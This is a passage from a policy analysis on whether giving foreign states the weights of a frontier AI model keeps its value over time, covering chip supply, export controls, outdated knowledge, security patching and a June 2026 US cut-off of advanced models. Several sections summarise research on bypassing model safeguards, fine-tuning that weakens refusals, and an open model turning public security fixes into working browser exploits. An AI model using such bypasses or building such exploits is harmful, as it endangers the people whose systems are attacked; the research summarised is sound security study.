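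These companies also own data centres in other countries, so a state may not control the chips on its territory. Abecassis and colleagues warn that renting foreign-owned compute creates vulnerabilities that grow over time. Hosting an American company's data centre in return for access has the same weakness if the company controls that access.

Buying chips outright is difficult too. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make most of the memory those chips need, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add computing power, and that this gives the United States more leverage over who gets the chips. A small state with the money to buy 3,500 chips would still be competing with companies that order hundreds of thousands.

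For some states, the US government is the main obstacle to getting enough computing power. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, and later loosened them. Since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

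The H200 is a generation older than the B200 and B300, and it runs a model as large as K3 very inefficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows an H200 producing 70 tokens a second at a fast response speed, for $4.85 per million tokens. At the same response speed, one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips produces 2,982 tokens a second, for $0.22 per million. A state limited to H200s would need 43 times as many chips to provide the same service.

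The true gap is probably smaller, because neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers have put much work into running K3 on the older generation. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 with its full million-token context on 32 H100s, which are older still. So export controls of this kind would not stop a state from running a transferred model, but they would raise the cost of each answer.

China could supply that computing power more easily than most states. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured against Nvidia's H100 chip) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the compute in the country. China also has its own chipmaker, Huawei, but Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

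If the United States gave China the weights of a frontier model, China could immediately run the model for a large number of people. A state with no smuggled chips and no domestic chip company like Huawei would first have to ask an American company or the US government for the hardware to run it.

### Weights keep, inference doesn't

Leicht compares AI exporters to oil exporters, but notes that AI importers are at a disadvantage because "you can't stockpile AI capability". A country can store oil to use during an embargo, but chips run inference when someone requests it, and idle chip time can't be saved for later. A state can store some results, for example by having the model translate its archives or repair old software before relations break down, but not answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

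A state can stockpile chips, but Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an AI chip at three to six years. If a state has replaced a quarter of its chips every year and the supplier stops selling, it will have three-quarters of its capacity after one year and half after two. If it bought them all at once, it will keep nearly all its capacity for about three years and then lose most of it quickly.

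Either way, the decline is much more gradual than a sudden loss of API access, and the chips will probably outlast the transferred model's lead of five to eight months over free models.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a state can't buy new chips, its share of the world's computing power will shrink at the same time as its officials want longer tasks done.

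Delivering the weights is therefore the easier part of keeping a promise of access. In Leicht's *Cut Off*, the main economic reason to expect restrictions on foreign customers is that every extra user takes up chips that the developer could use for training or for customers at home. Handing over the weights uses none of the developer's chips, so a supplier short of computing power could still deliver them in full and on time. The recipient would then have to find the computing power to run the model.

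If the agreement doesn't cover chips, the recipient still depends on a foreign supplier for hardware. For most states outside China, that supplier is Nvidia or another American company, and the US government can stop its exports. It could keep its promise about the weights and still make them nearly useless by refusing export licences for the chips.

### When old weights become the expensive option

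Even if the state has enough chips, the transferred model can become a poor use of them, because newer models do the same work with less hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI estimates a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level of performance.

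In the lower estimate, serving the 10 million chat users costs $10 million a year. At the slower trend, a new model of the same ability could reduce that to $1 to $2 million after one year and $100,000 to $400,000 after two. The state with the old model would still be paying $10 million a year.

Part of the fall in price comes from better chips, which a state under an embargo can't buy. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows about 30% a year. Newer chips have improved faster than that at inference, since Epoch AI also reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Even after both gains are counted, better models, better software and lower profit margins would still cut the price two- to fourfold each year. The models and software also work on old chips, so a state with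 a fixed number of chips can serve more people by replacing its transferred model with a newer free one of equal ability, as soon as one exists.

Small free models improve quickly as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, a state that receives a model needing eight data-centre chips will be able to run a similarly capable one on a gaming computer about a year later.

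More recent evidence points the same way but is weaker. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports, based on a single coding test, that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o about two years after GPT-4o came out.

New chips will make running a transferred model on B300s look even more expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* repeats Nvidia's estimate that its next generation will do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the B300's generation. This is the manufacturer's best case, but if even a small part of it holds up, a state using B300s will pay several times as much per answer as a rival with new chips.

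Leicht points out that efficiency gains will make today's best capability cheap next year but won't make next year's best model cheaper than today's best model is now, and that frontier capabilities have become more expensive. Falling prices therefore do little for a state that must keep up with a well-equipped rival.

Falling prices help a state that only wants essential services to continue after a cut-off. One B300 server, at the retail rent of $3 per chip per hour, costs about $210,000 a year. At the chat rates used above, and allowing for peaks, it could serve between 23,000 and 70,000 people, enough for a large ministry or a country's hospital administrators. A second server in another city, in case the first fails, brings the cost to $420,000. Hyperstack's 32 older H100s cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, so even a state that can only get old chips could afford a basic service.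 Buying the machines would be wiser than renting them.

Nearly every government could set up a fallback of this size, and it gets cheaper each year as smaller models catch up with larger ones. The same trend weakens the case for running transferred weights on it. By the time the state needs its fallback, a free model may do the same work on a quarter of the chips, and the engineers who look after the server could install it in a day. The transferred model would still be the better choice for tasks that free models do badly, or if developers had stopped publishing weights.

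## Updates, security patches and the knowledge to operate a model

A state with the weights and enough chips can use a model on the day it arrives. The developer's own customers also benefit from engineers who keep working on the service after release, connecting the model to search engines, blocking new forms of misuse, patching the servers and correcting faults that users report. A state that receives only the weights gets none of this unless its own staff can do the work.

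### Knowledge that ends at the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text it learned from. Developers need several months after that for further training and tests, so even a new model is a little out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives their cutoffs as April and June. If a state received such a model on release day and the model kept its lead over free models for five to eight months, its knowledge would be eight to 13 months old when the lead ended.

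Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, including footballers' clubs, company results and drug labels. Without a web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the current answer to 24 of 103 questions, or 23%. The error rate in a ministry would be much lower, because most questions that officials ask concern things that haven't changed, but officials would have difficulty knowing which answers to distrust.

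A model's confidence doesn't help identify which of its facts are outdated. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models with knowledge cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. The usual ways of spotting a doubtful answer, such as measuring how evenly the model spread probability across possible words, detected outdated facts about as well as chance. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Building one requires access to the weights, so a state with its own copy could do it but an API customer couldn't. Nobody knows yet whether it works as well on a model hundreds of times larger.

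A model's knowledge is also less current than its stated cutoff suggests. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were steadily less accurate on newer clinical guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. One likely reason is that older guidelines appear in far more documents. A health ministry should therefore expect a model to have weak knowledge of the last few years before its cutoff and none of anything later.

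### Software that has changed since training

Programmers build on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain and change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared models on library functions that had changed between versions and those that had stayed the same. Even the strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changed functions, and the gap was widest for the latest versions. Telling the model which version to use made no difference. The errors are easy to miss because code that uses an outdated function often still runs.

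Outdated choices can be insecure as well as inconvenient. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 real programming questions and asked them to name the version of each library they used. In 37% to 56% of the tasks, at least one version had a publicly known security flaw, and most of these flawed versions had one rated high or critical. The models favoured versions 9 to 31 months older than their training cutoffs, and in most cases the flaw was public before the cutoff.

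Even a brand-new model chooses software versions with known security flaws. The problem will get worse in a frozen copy, since researchers keep finding flaws in the old versions it chooses. Asking models to choose safe versions barely helped, but giving them a current list of versions from an outside source substantially reduced the number of flaws. Maintaining that list would be one of the cheapest and most useful jobs for a ministry that uses a transferred model to write software.

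### Safeguards that nobody revises

A transfer of weights includes the refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the developer's filters or the staff who look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

The difference between hosted models and released weights matters most when somebody finds a new way around the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, explains that a company hosting its own model can give every user a fix at once. After the weights are released, a fix works only if each holder chooses to install it. A state cut off by its supplier wouldn't receive the fix.

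When a model relies on its own refusals, its safeguards can be easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Part of the gap probably comes from protections around Claude that a file of weights wouldn't contain.

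Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was Z.ai's last chance to strengthen the weights, since a developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

If a government offers a model to 10 million citizens, some of them will ask for help with fraud or hacking, so the ministry will need filters and people to watch for abuse. It might think it can do without these safeguards if only its own officials use the model. Ways of getting past safeguards also keep improving. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as keeping pace with the protections of the newest models, so protection that is good enough at delivery will weaken even though the file stays the same.

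The recipient can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often fail to detect this change. A state that adapts the model for its tax office, and later for its courts, would have to repeat the safety tests each time.

### Servers, tools and know-how

A model needs an inference server, a program that loads the weights, queues users' requests and divides up the chips' memory. Like other software, inference servers have security flaws. In August 2025 the security firm Wiz reported several flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server that together let an outsider take over the machine without a password, and Nvidia released a patch. Three months later another firm, Oligo Security, reported that several inference servers, including vLLM, contained the same unsafe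 code because programmers had copied it from one project to another. An intruder on such a server could read officials' questions or steal the weights, so the supplier also has reason to worry about whether the recipient installs patches.

Operators have little time to install these patches. According to Digital Today's report on Google's *M-Trends 2026*, attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure. They took less than ten hours to use one in Marimo, a tool for writing and running code. A state that builds services around its model would probably use tools of this kind, though neither is an inference server.

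Much of this software is open source, so anyone can download the patches and a hostile supplier would find it hard to withhold them. Support for a closed model is harder to get. Volunteers and companies have adapted vLLM to Kimi K3 and other free models, but nobody outside the developer has run a closed one. If the developer delivers its private serving software with the weights, the recipient depends on the developer for patches. Otherwise, the recipient's engineers have to adapt public serving software to a model they have never seen.

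Mistakes in that work are hard to notice because a badly configured model usually still answers, but less well. *How far behind are open models* describes testers who choose their hosting companies carefully for this reason. A recipient can check its installation by asking it and the developer's version the same questions and comparing the answers, but only while it still has access to the developer's version.

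A model's performance also depends partly on the tools connected to it. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with other companies' search tools than with OpenAI's own. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B did about equally well with both of the tools they compared. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to work with its own search. A state that received GPT-5.4's weights without that search tool would then get worse performance than it saw when it tried the model before signing, and a benchmark score from the developer's own service would overstate what the state was getting.

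### Attackers with newer models

A state also has to patch its browsers, phones and office computers, and AI has shortened the time available to do so. Software makers often publish a fix some days before it reaches users, and during this patch gap an attacker can learn about the flaw from the fix. Until recently, few people had the skill to do that quickly.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether a free model could do this. To imitate an unskilled hacker with little money, they gave GLM-5.3 a series of Firefox releases and only the information that was public when each one came out. The model had up to 48 hours per release. It received no further help after its first instruction (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*).

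GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a safe test environment. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused the work.

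The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They told Firefox's developer, Mozilla, about a flaw that Mozilla hadn't yet published, and it fixed the flaw in the next release.

Closed models could do this earlier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches and 21 patches for the core of Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set, even though Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret. The slowest took under six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Open models could do similar work within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models match closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down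 from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Suppose a state received the best model of November 2026 and never got another. By the middle of 2027, anyone could probably download a model that was equally good at hacking, and the latest closed models would be better. The state's model would be no better at finding flaws than on the first day, so attackers' models would find some that it missed.

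Mozilla's experience suggests how large that difference can be. A search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Two versions later, a search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not account for the whole increase. Still, a defender using only the older model would probably have left many of those flaws unfixed.

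Everyone who uses Firefox got those 271 fixes, whatever model their government had. A state can therefore rely on the makers of widely used software to search it for flaws with the newest models. No foreign company will do that for the state's own tax system or the control software of its power grid, so relying on a frozen model does the most harm there.

For everything else, the state mainly has to install patches faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Epoch's attacks took less than two days. Axios points out that security teams often have to test a patch before installing it, and that many patches require switching systems off for a while. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether free models help attackers more than defenders overall, but slow patching and an old model each leave a defender worse off.

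### What a recipient can do alone

Retrieval is the easiest remedy for outdated knowledge. A program searches a collection of current documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. This requires neither the original training data nor any change to the weights. In the test by Walters and colleagues, search raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on facts that had changed from 23% to 92%, not counting questions it declined to answer. Open-weight models with search scored between 86% and 95%.

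Search helps less on harder questions. Hu and colleagues tested models on fast-changing subjects, including some questions that the writers had revised until the best models failed. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 70% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 17% to 40%. The leading models' remaining errors came mainly from conflicting information, as they often found the right document and then followed a wrong one.

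Models also sometimes fail to use the information they retrieve. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Putting the correct page in the prompt prevents most such errors, but Qwen3-8B, a small model, still accepted the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases.

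Current documentation helps with code in the same way. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 mostly small and older models on 270 changes to software libraries. When a model had only a short note about the change, 43% of the code that used the new function ran, compared with 66% when it had full documentation.

Every retrieval uses computing power. If the model reads four pages of 5,000 tokens each to answer a question, it uses 20,000 tokens, as many as the estimate of 380 to 1,160 chips assumed a chat user would need in a whole day. One such question per person per day would roughly double the number of chips needed. The state also needs a search engine that works after a cut-off, and most of the good ones belong to foreign companies. A library of its own laws, medical guidelines and software manuals would be easier to protect and would cover much of what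 officials ask.

Fine-tuning is well suited to adapting a model to local forms and languages, and the recipient can do it with its own examples. The computing is cheap once the servers are in place. A day-long run on 64 B300 chips would cost about $4,600 at $3 per chip-hour. Preparing good examples and repeating the safety tests would cost more.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to add new facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on three small models, and retrieval did better, including on questions about recent events. A recipient that wants current knowledge should therefore update the documents the model retrieves from instead of fine-tuning the model.

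Further training can make a model more capable, and there is good evidence that it doesn't always require starting again. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training covers the later stages of training, including practice on tasks. GLM-5.3 became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), such techniques account for a growing share of the improvement in general-purpose AI.

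The cost of upgrading an existing model can be modest. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million spent training V3. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and a 2026 frontier model would cost far more.

A recipient would have two disadvantages compared with Z.ai and DeepSeek. First, those companies started from their own base models, whereas a transfer might include only the finished version, which is harder to train further. Second, post-training needs thousands of practice tasks, each with a reliable way to mark the result, and a state that has wound up its AI programme has probably lost the people who know how to create them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more tasks than its developers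 could build, so it had AI agents build them.

Moving the cutoff forward is harder still. The recipient could continue the first stage of training with newer text, but a model trained only on new text tends to lose some of what it learned before. Developers prevent this by mixing in older data, which the recipient doesn't have. The recipient would then have to repeat much of the post-training without the developer's tasks. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data.

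The agreement may also forbid a state from making larger updates to the model on its own. A state that has promised not to build advanced AI could hardly run a large training programme on a frontier model, even to keep it up to date. Retrieval wouldn't break such a promise, and small fine-tuning runs probably wouldn't either.

**Community support** is free for open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) found more than 250 publications that required access to a model's weights. Users of a popular free model can expect other people to find its faults, adapt it to new chips and publish improved versions.

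A transferred closed model would have no such community, since the supplier would insist that the recipient keep the weights secret. A free model with the same benchmark score would therefore be easier to keep running, and so worth more. A state might sensibly switch before the free model has fully caught up, which shortens the period for which the transferred model is the better choice, perhaps by a month or two.

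| Method | Cost | Measured effect | Does it need the original data or code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A current document collection, and perhaps 20,000 extra tokens per question | GPT-5.6 Luna: 23% to 92% on changed facts | No |
| Fine-tuning | A few thousand dollars of computing per run, plus examples and safety tests | Worse than retrieval at adding facts, in small models | No |
| More post-training | $294,000 of computing for DeepSeek-R1, without salaries | R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 | No, but it needs a base model and many practice tasks |
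| Training on newer text | At least the computing for a long training run | A later cutoff, with some loss of older abilities | Original data limits the loss |
| Community support | Free | Hard to measure, and absent for a secret model | No |

### How long developers support a model

Even a friendly supplier might not support a model for long. Developers publish retirement dates for their older models, and these often come soon after release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, after 16 months. Claude 3 Opus was available for 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after its release.

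These schedules concern access to a service, so they are only indirect evidence of how long engineers would support a copy in another country. But a company has little reason to keep people working on a model it no longer sells. The engineers who knew its quirks move to its successors and maintain filters and tools for those models instead. A state that plans to use transferred weights for five years should expect to maintain them alone for at least three.

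## What governments want from access to AI

Maintaining a transferred model is worthwhile only if the model does something the state needs and can't easily get elsewhere. The best evidence of what states need comes from June 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to end foreign access to its two most advanced models. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it led several governments to tell Washington what they wanted.

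### The June 2026 cut-off

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, they used the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 others that Anthropic did not name. US agencies and the UK's AI Security Institute also had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU. Most other governments and central banks had no access.

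On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of countries that includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States.

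A week later Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

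Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that customers could still use all its other models. Taken literally, this means foreign partners that already had Mythos Preview could keep using it.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same flaws, and many of them, including the free Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the flaws too, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem and lost the government's trust (*Trump admin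 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. International Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

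### What governments asked for

The leaders of the G7 met at Evian in France three days after the order. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and the G7 governments would use the models for cyber defence (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). Most of the lobbying was aimed at Lutnick at the opening dinner.

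President Macron of France then led talks with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told reporters that the technology's potential should be available to all countries, but that Europe had to catch up (The National, 2026).

The leaders' formal agreement was much narrower. It covers shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for testing AI models (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Only later reports mentioned a trusted-partner programme.

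The EU made its request while joining Pax Silica, an American initiative from late 2025 to secure the supply of AI chips, critical minerals and related technology among friendly states. Members sign a declaration that is not legally binding. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reported in June that the European Commission would ask Washington to confirm the EU's access to advanced chips without export restrictions. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that it signed on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off.

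When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, travelled to Washington for a signing, his main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. He did not get even an informal one, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. The one informal assurance the EU had received was that it would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology.

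India did slightly better. Its government says Washington pledged that access to AI would continue (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). Such a pledge is easy to make, and the American government had just shown how quickly it could act.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European allies were again demanding access to Mythos before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but the official programme barely mentioned the subject. In August Washington drafted a letter warning the 35 states that had signed Pax Silica or a related statement on AI that they could not also join China's rival AI framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*). To keep American access, a state may therefore have to give up Chinese offers.

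None of these governments appears to have asked for weights. Rose and colleagues, Bitter and Reiners describe requests for access, chips and guarantees, but none for a copy of a model. A government may have asked in private. But a company that vets each hospital and water supplier before letting it use Mythos would be very unlikely to send the weights abroad, and a foreign ministry would know that.

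The EU also wanted a guarantee covering future models, and the G7 governments wanted to use whichever model was best at any given time. A copy of Mythos Preview would not have met either request for long.

Governments that want weights can already download open-weight models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that restrictions like the June order will push more countries towards these models and national projects. Its examples include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

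### Whether the "kill switch" is real

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to turn models off a "kill switch". Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He argues that the administration reacted in haste to a supposed flaw and used export controls because it had no other tool, and that if it wanted to coerce allies, it could find ways that don't require its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

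The details of the order support his account of the motive. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and in practice cut off American customers too, which would be an odd way to pressure Brussels. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, also said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

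The motive for a shutdown matters less to a hospital whose software has stopped working. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) that companies' flagship products can disappear with little warning. RUSI draws the same lesson for allied governments and adds that the US government increasingly decides who gets access by criteria that outsiders cannot see. An executive order of 2 June gave the US government early sight of new models above a classified threshold.

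Chatham House had warned nine days before the cut-off that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. By October Reiners himself was calling on Washington to guarantee European access. He wrote that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 summit.

The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates a total cut-off, which would stop a country using any American AI, from a restriction on the newest models. There was no total cut-off in June, but there were two restrictions of the second kind, one on Anthropic and one on OpenAI, and more are likely.

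Transferred weights protect a state against a total cut-off, but they would not have helped in June, when everything older than the restricted models stayed on sale. Only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 itself, delivered within three days of release, would have been useful that month.

### Absolute and relative value

A model has absolute value for work that it does equally well whatever models others have. If it can translate a court judgment, sort a ministry's post or explain fractions to a twelve-year-old, it can still do so in two years, even if another country has a better model by then.

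In some work, a model's value depends on how it compares with what rivals have. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software is much less valuable once attackers can find the same flaws. The same is true of models used for trading on financial markets, military planning, and any business where customers go to whoever is slightly better or cheaper.

Some jobs become competitive when other people start using better models. Checking planning applications with a model is clerical work until applicants use newer models to write longer applications with better-hidden faults. A pupil gains from a good AI tutor, but she loses part of that gain if an exam ranks her against pupils with better tutors.

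A temporary lead in AI can also bring lasting benefits. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A state with its own copy of Mythos could have used that time to search its tax system and power grid for flaws, and its repairs would have lasted. It would have needed enough engineers to check and repair what it found. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and the company says that checking and repairing them now takes longer than finding them.

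### Near-frontier or good enough

Leicht argues that importing countries need AI close to the frontier in three fields. In business, companies with weaker models lose customers to companies with stronger ones, and he expects AI to make competition faster and more international. He points to high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to gain microseconds. In administration, a government with weak AI may be overwhelmed by regulatory filings, legal challenges and fake media produced with better AI. In security, attackers will have strong models, whether stolen, jailbroken or free, and a defender needs AI at least as good.

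*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, acknowledges that good-enough AI could meet many countries' economic, development and security goals. The memo summarises a discussion on 17 June, five days into the cut-off, in which Carnegie and Stanford researchers and outside experts considered why so many states seek control over their own AI. National projects tend to aim for cheaper models that handle local languages and speech or images. The memo also notes that few countries have worked out which of their uses need frontier models.

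Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the premise that frontier models are the core of all economic value and that Europe must beg for them. She calls such proposals "half-baked fantasies" that fail basic economics, and points out that Europe already has industrial data and expertise. RUSI adds that attention to frontier models can distract governments from ordinary security measures, such as authentication and protection against phishing.

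Leicht is most convincing on security. Firefox fixes jumped after Mozilla switched to a newer model, which is the sort of difference he has in mind, though the model doesn't explain the whole increase. His business argument relies on trading and AI development, the two industries where tiny advantages matter most. Most firms probably don't depend on such small advantages, and a furniture maker can stay in business with a slightly older model. His administrative argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

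Both positions weaken the case for a one-time transfer. If a state needs near-frontier AI, a transferred model stops being good enough within months, as better closed models come out. If good-enough AI will do, the state can download a free model. Transferred weights are the best choice only for work that the transferred model does well enough and free models don't. The gap between them is about 8 points at handover and usually closes in five to eight months.

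According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, even countries content with free models may want assured access to the frontier for a few exceptional capabilities, and the United States could offer it in exchange for safety and security commitments. This demand is closer to what governments asked for in June, and the exchange is nearly the one that Dennis and colleagues proposed. A copy of one model is a poor way to meet the demand, because most of its capabilities are ordinary and the few exceptional ones soon become ordinary.

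According to the memo, the bargain is unlikely to work. Many countries don't regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust they would need leverage, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Many also think catastrophic risks from AI are remote, so a request for safety commitments would mean less to them than one about jobs.

### What old weights are worth in four futures

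How wide that band will be depends on two things nobody can predict well. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026) identify them as how quickly the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than free or inexpensive alternatives. Progress can be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four possible scenarios.

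In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few build systems that others can't copy, partly because the developers have found ways to block distillation, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access. Judging by the names of the other three scenarios, Transform or Die combines fast progress with a small premium, Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large one, and Adopt for Advantage combines slow progress with a small one.

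The margin formula divides the lead at handover by the yearly gain of free models to give a number of months for each world. The inputs below are invented but plausible. The frontier gain of 6 points a year matches the pace of models without step-by-step reasoning, and 28 matches the pace in the second half of 2026. In Chokepoint World, free models gain half as fast as the frontier, so the gap keeps growing.

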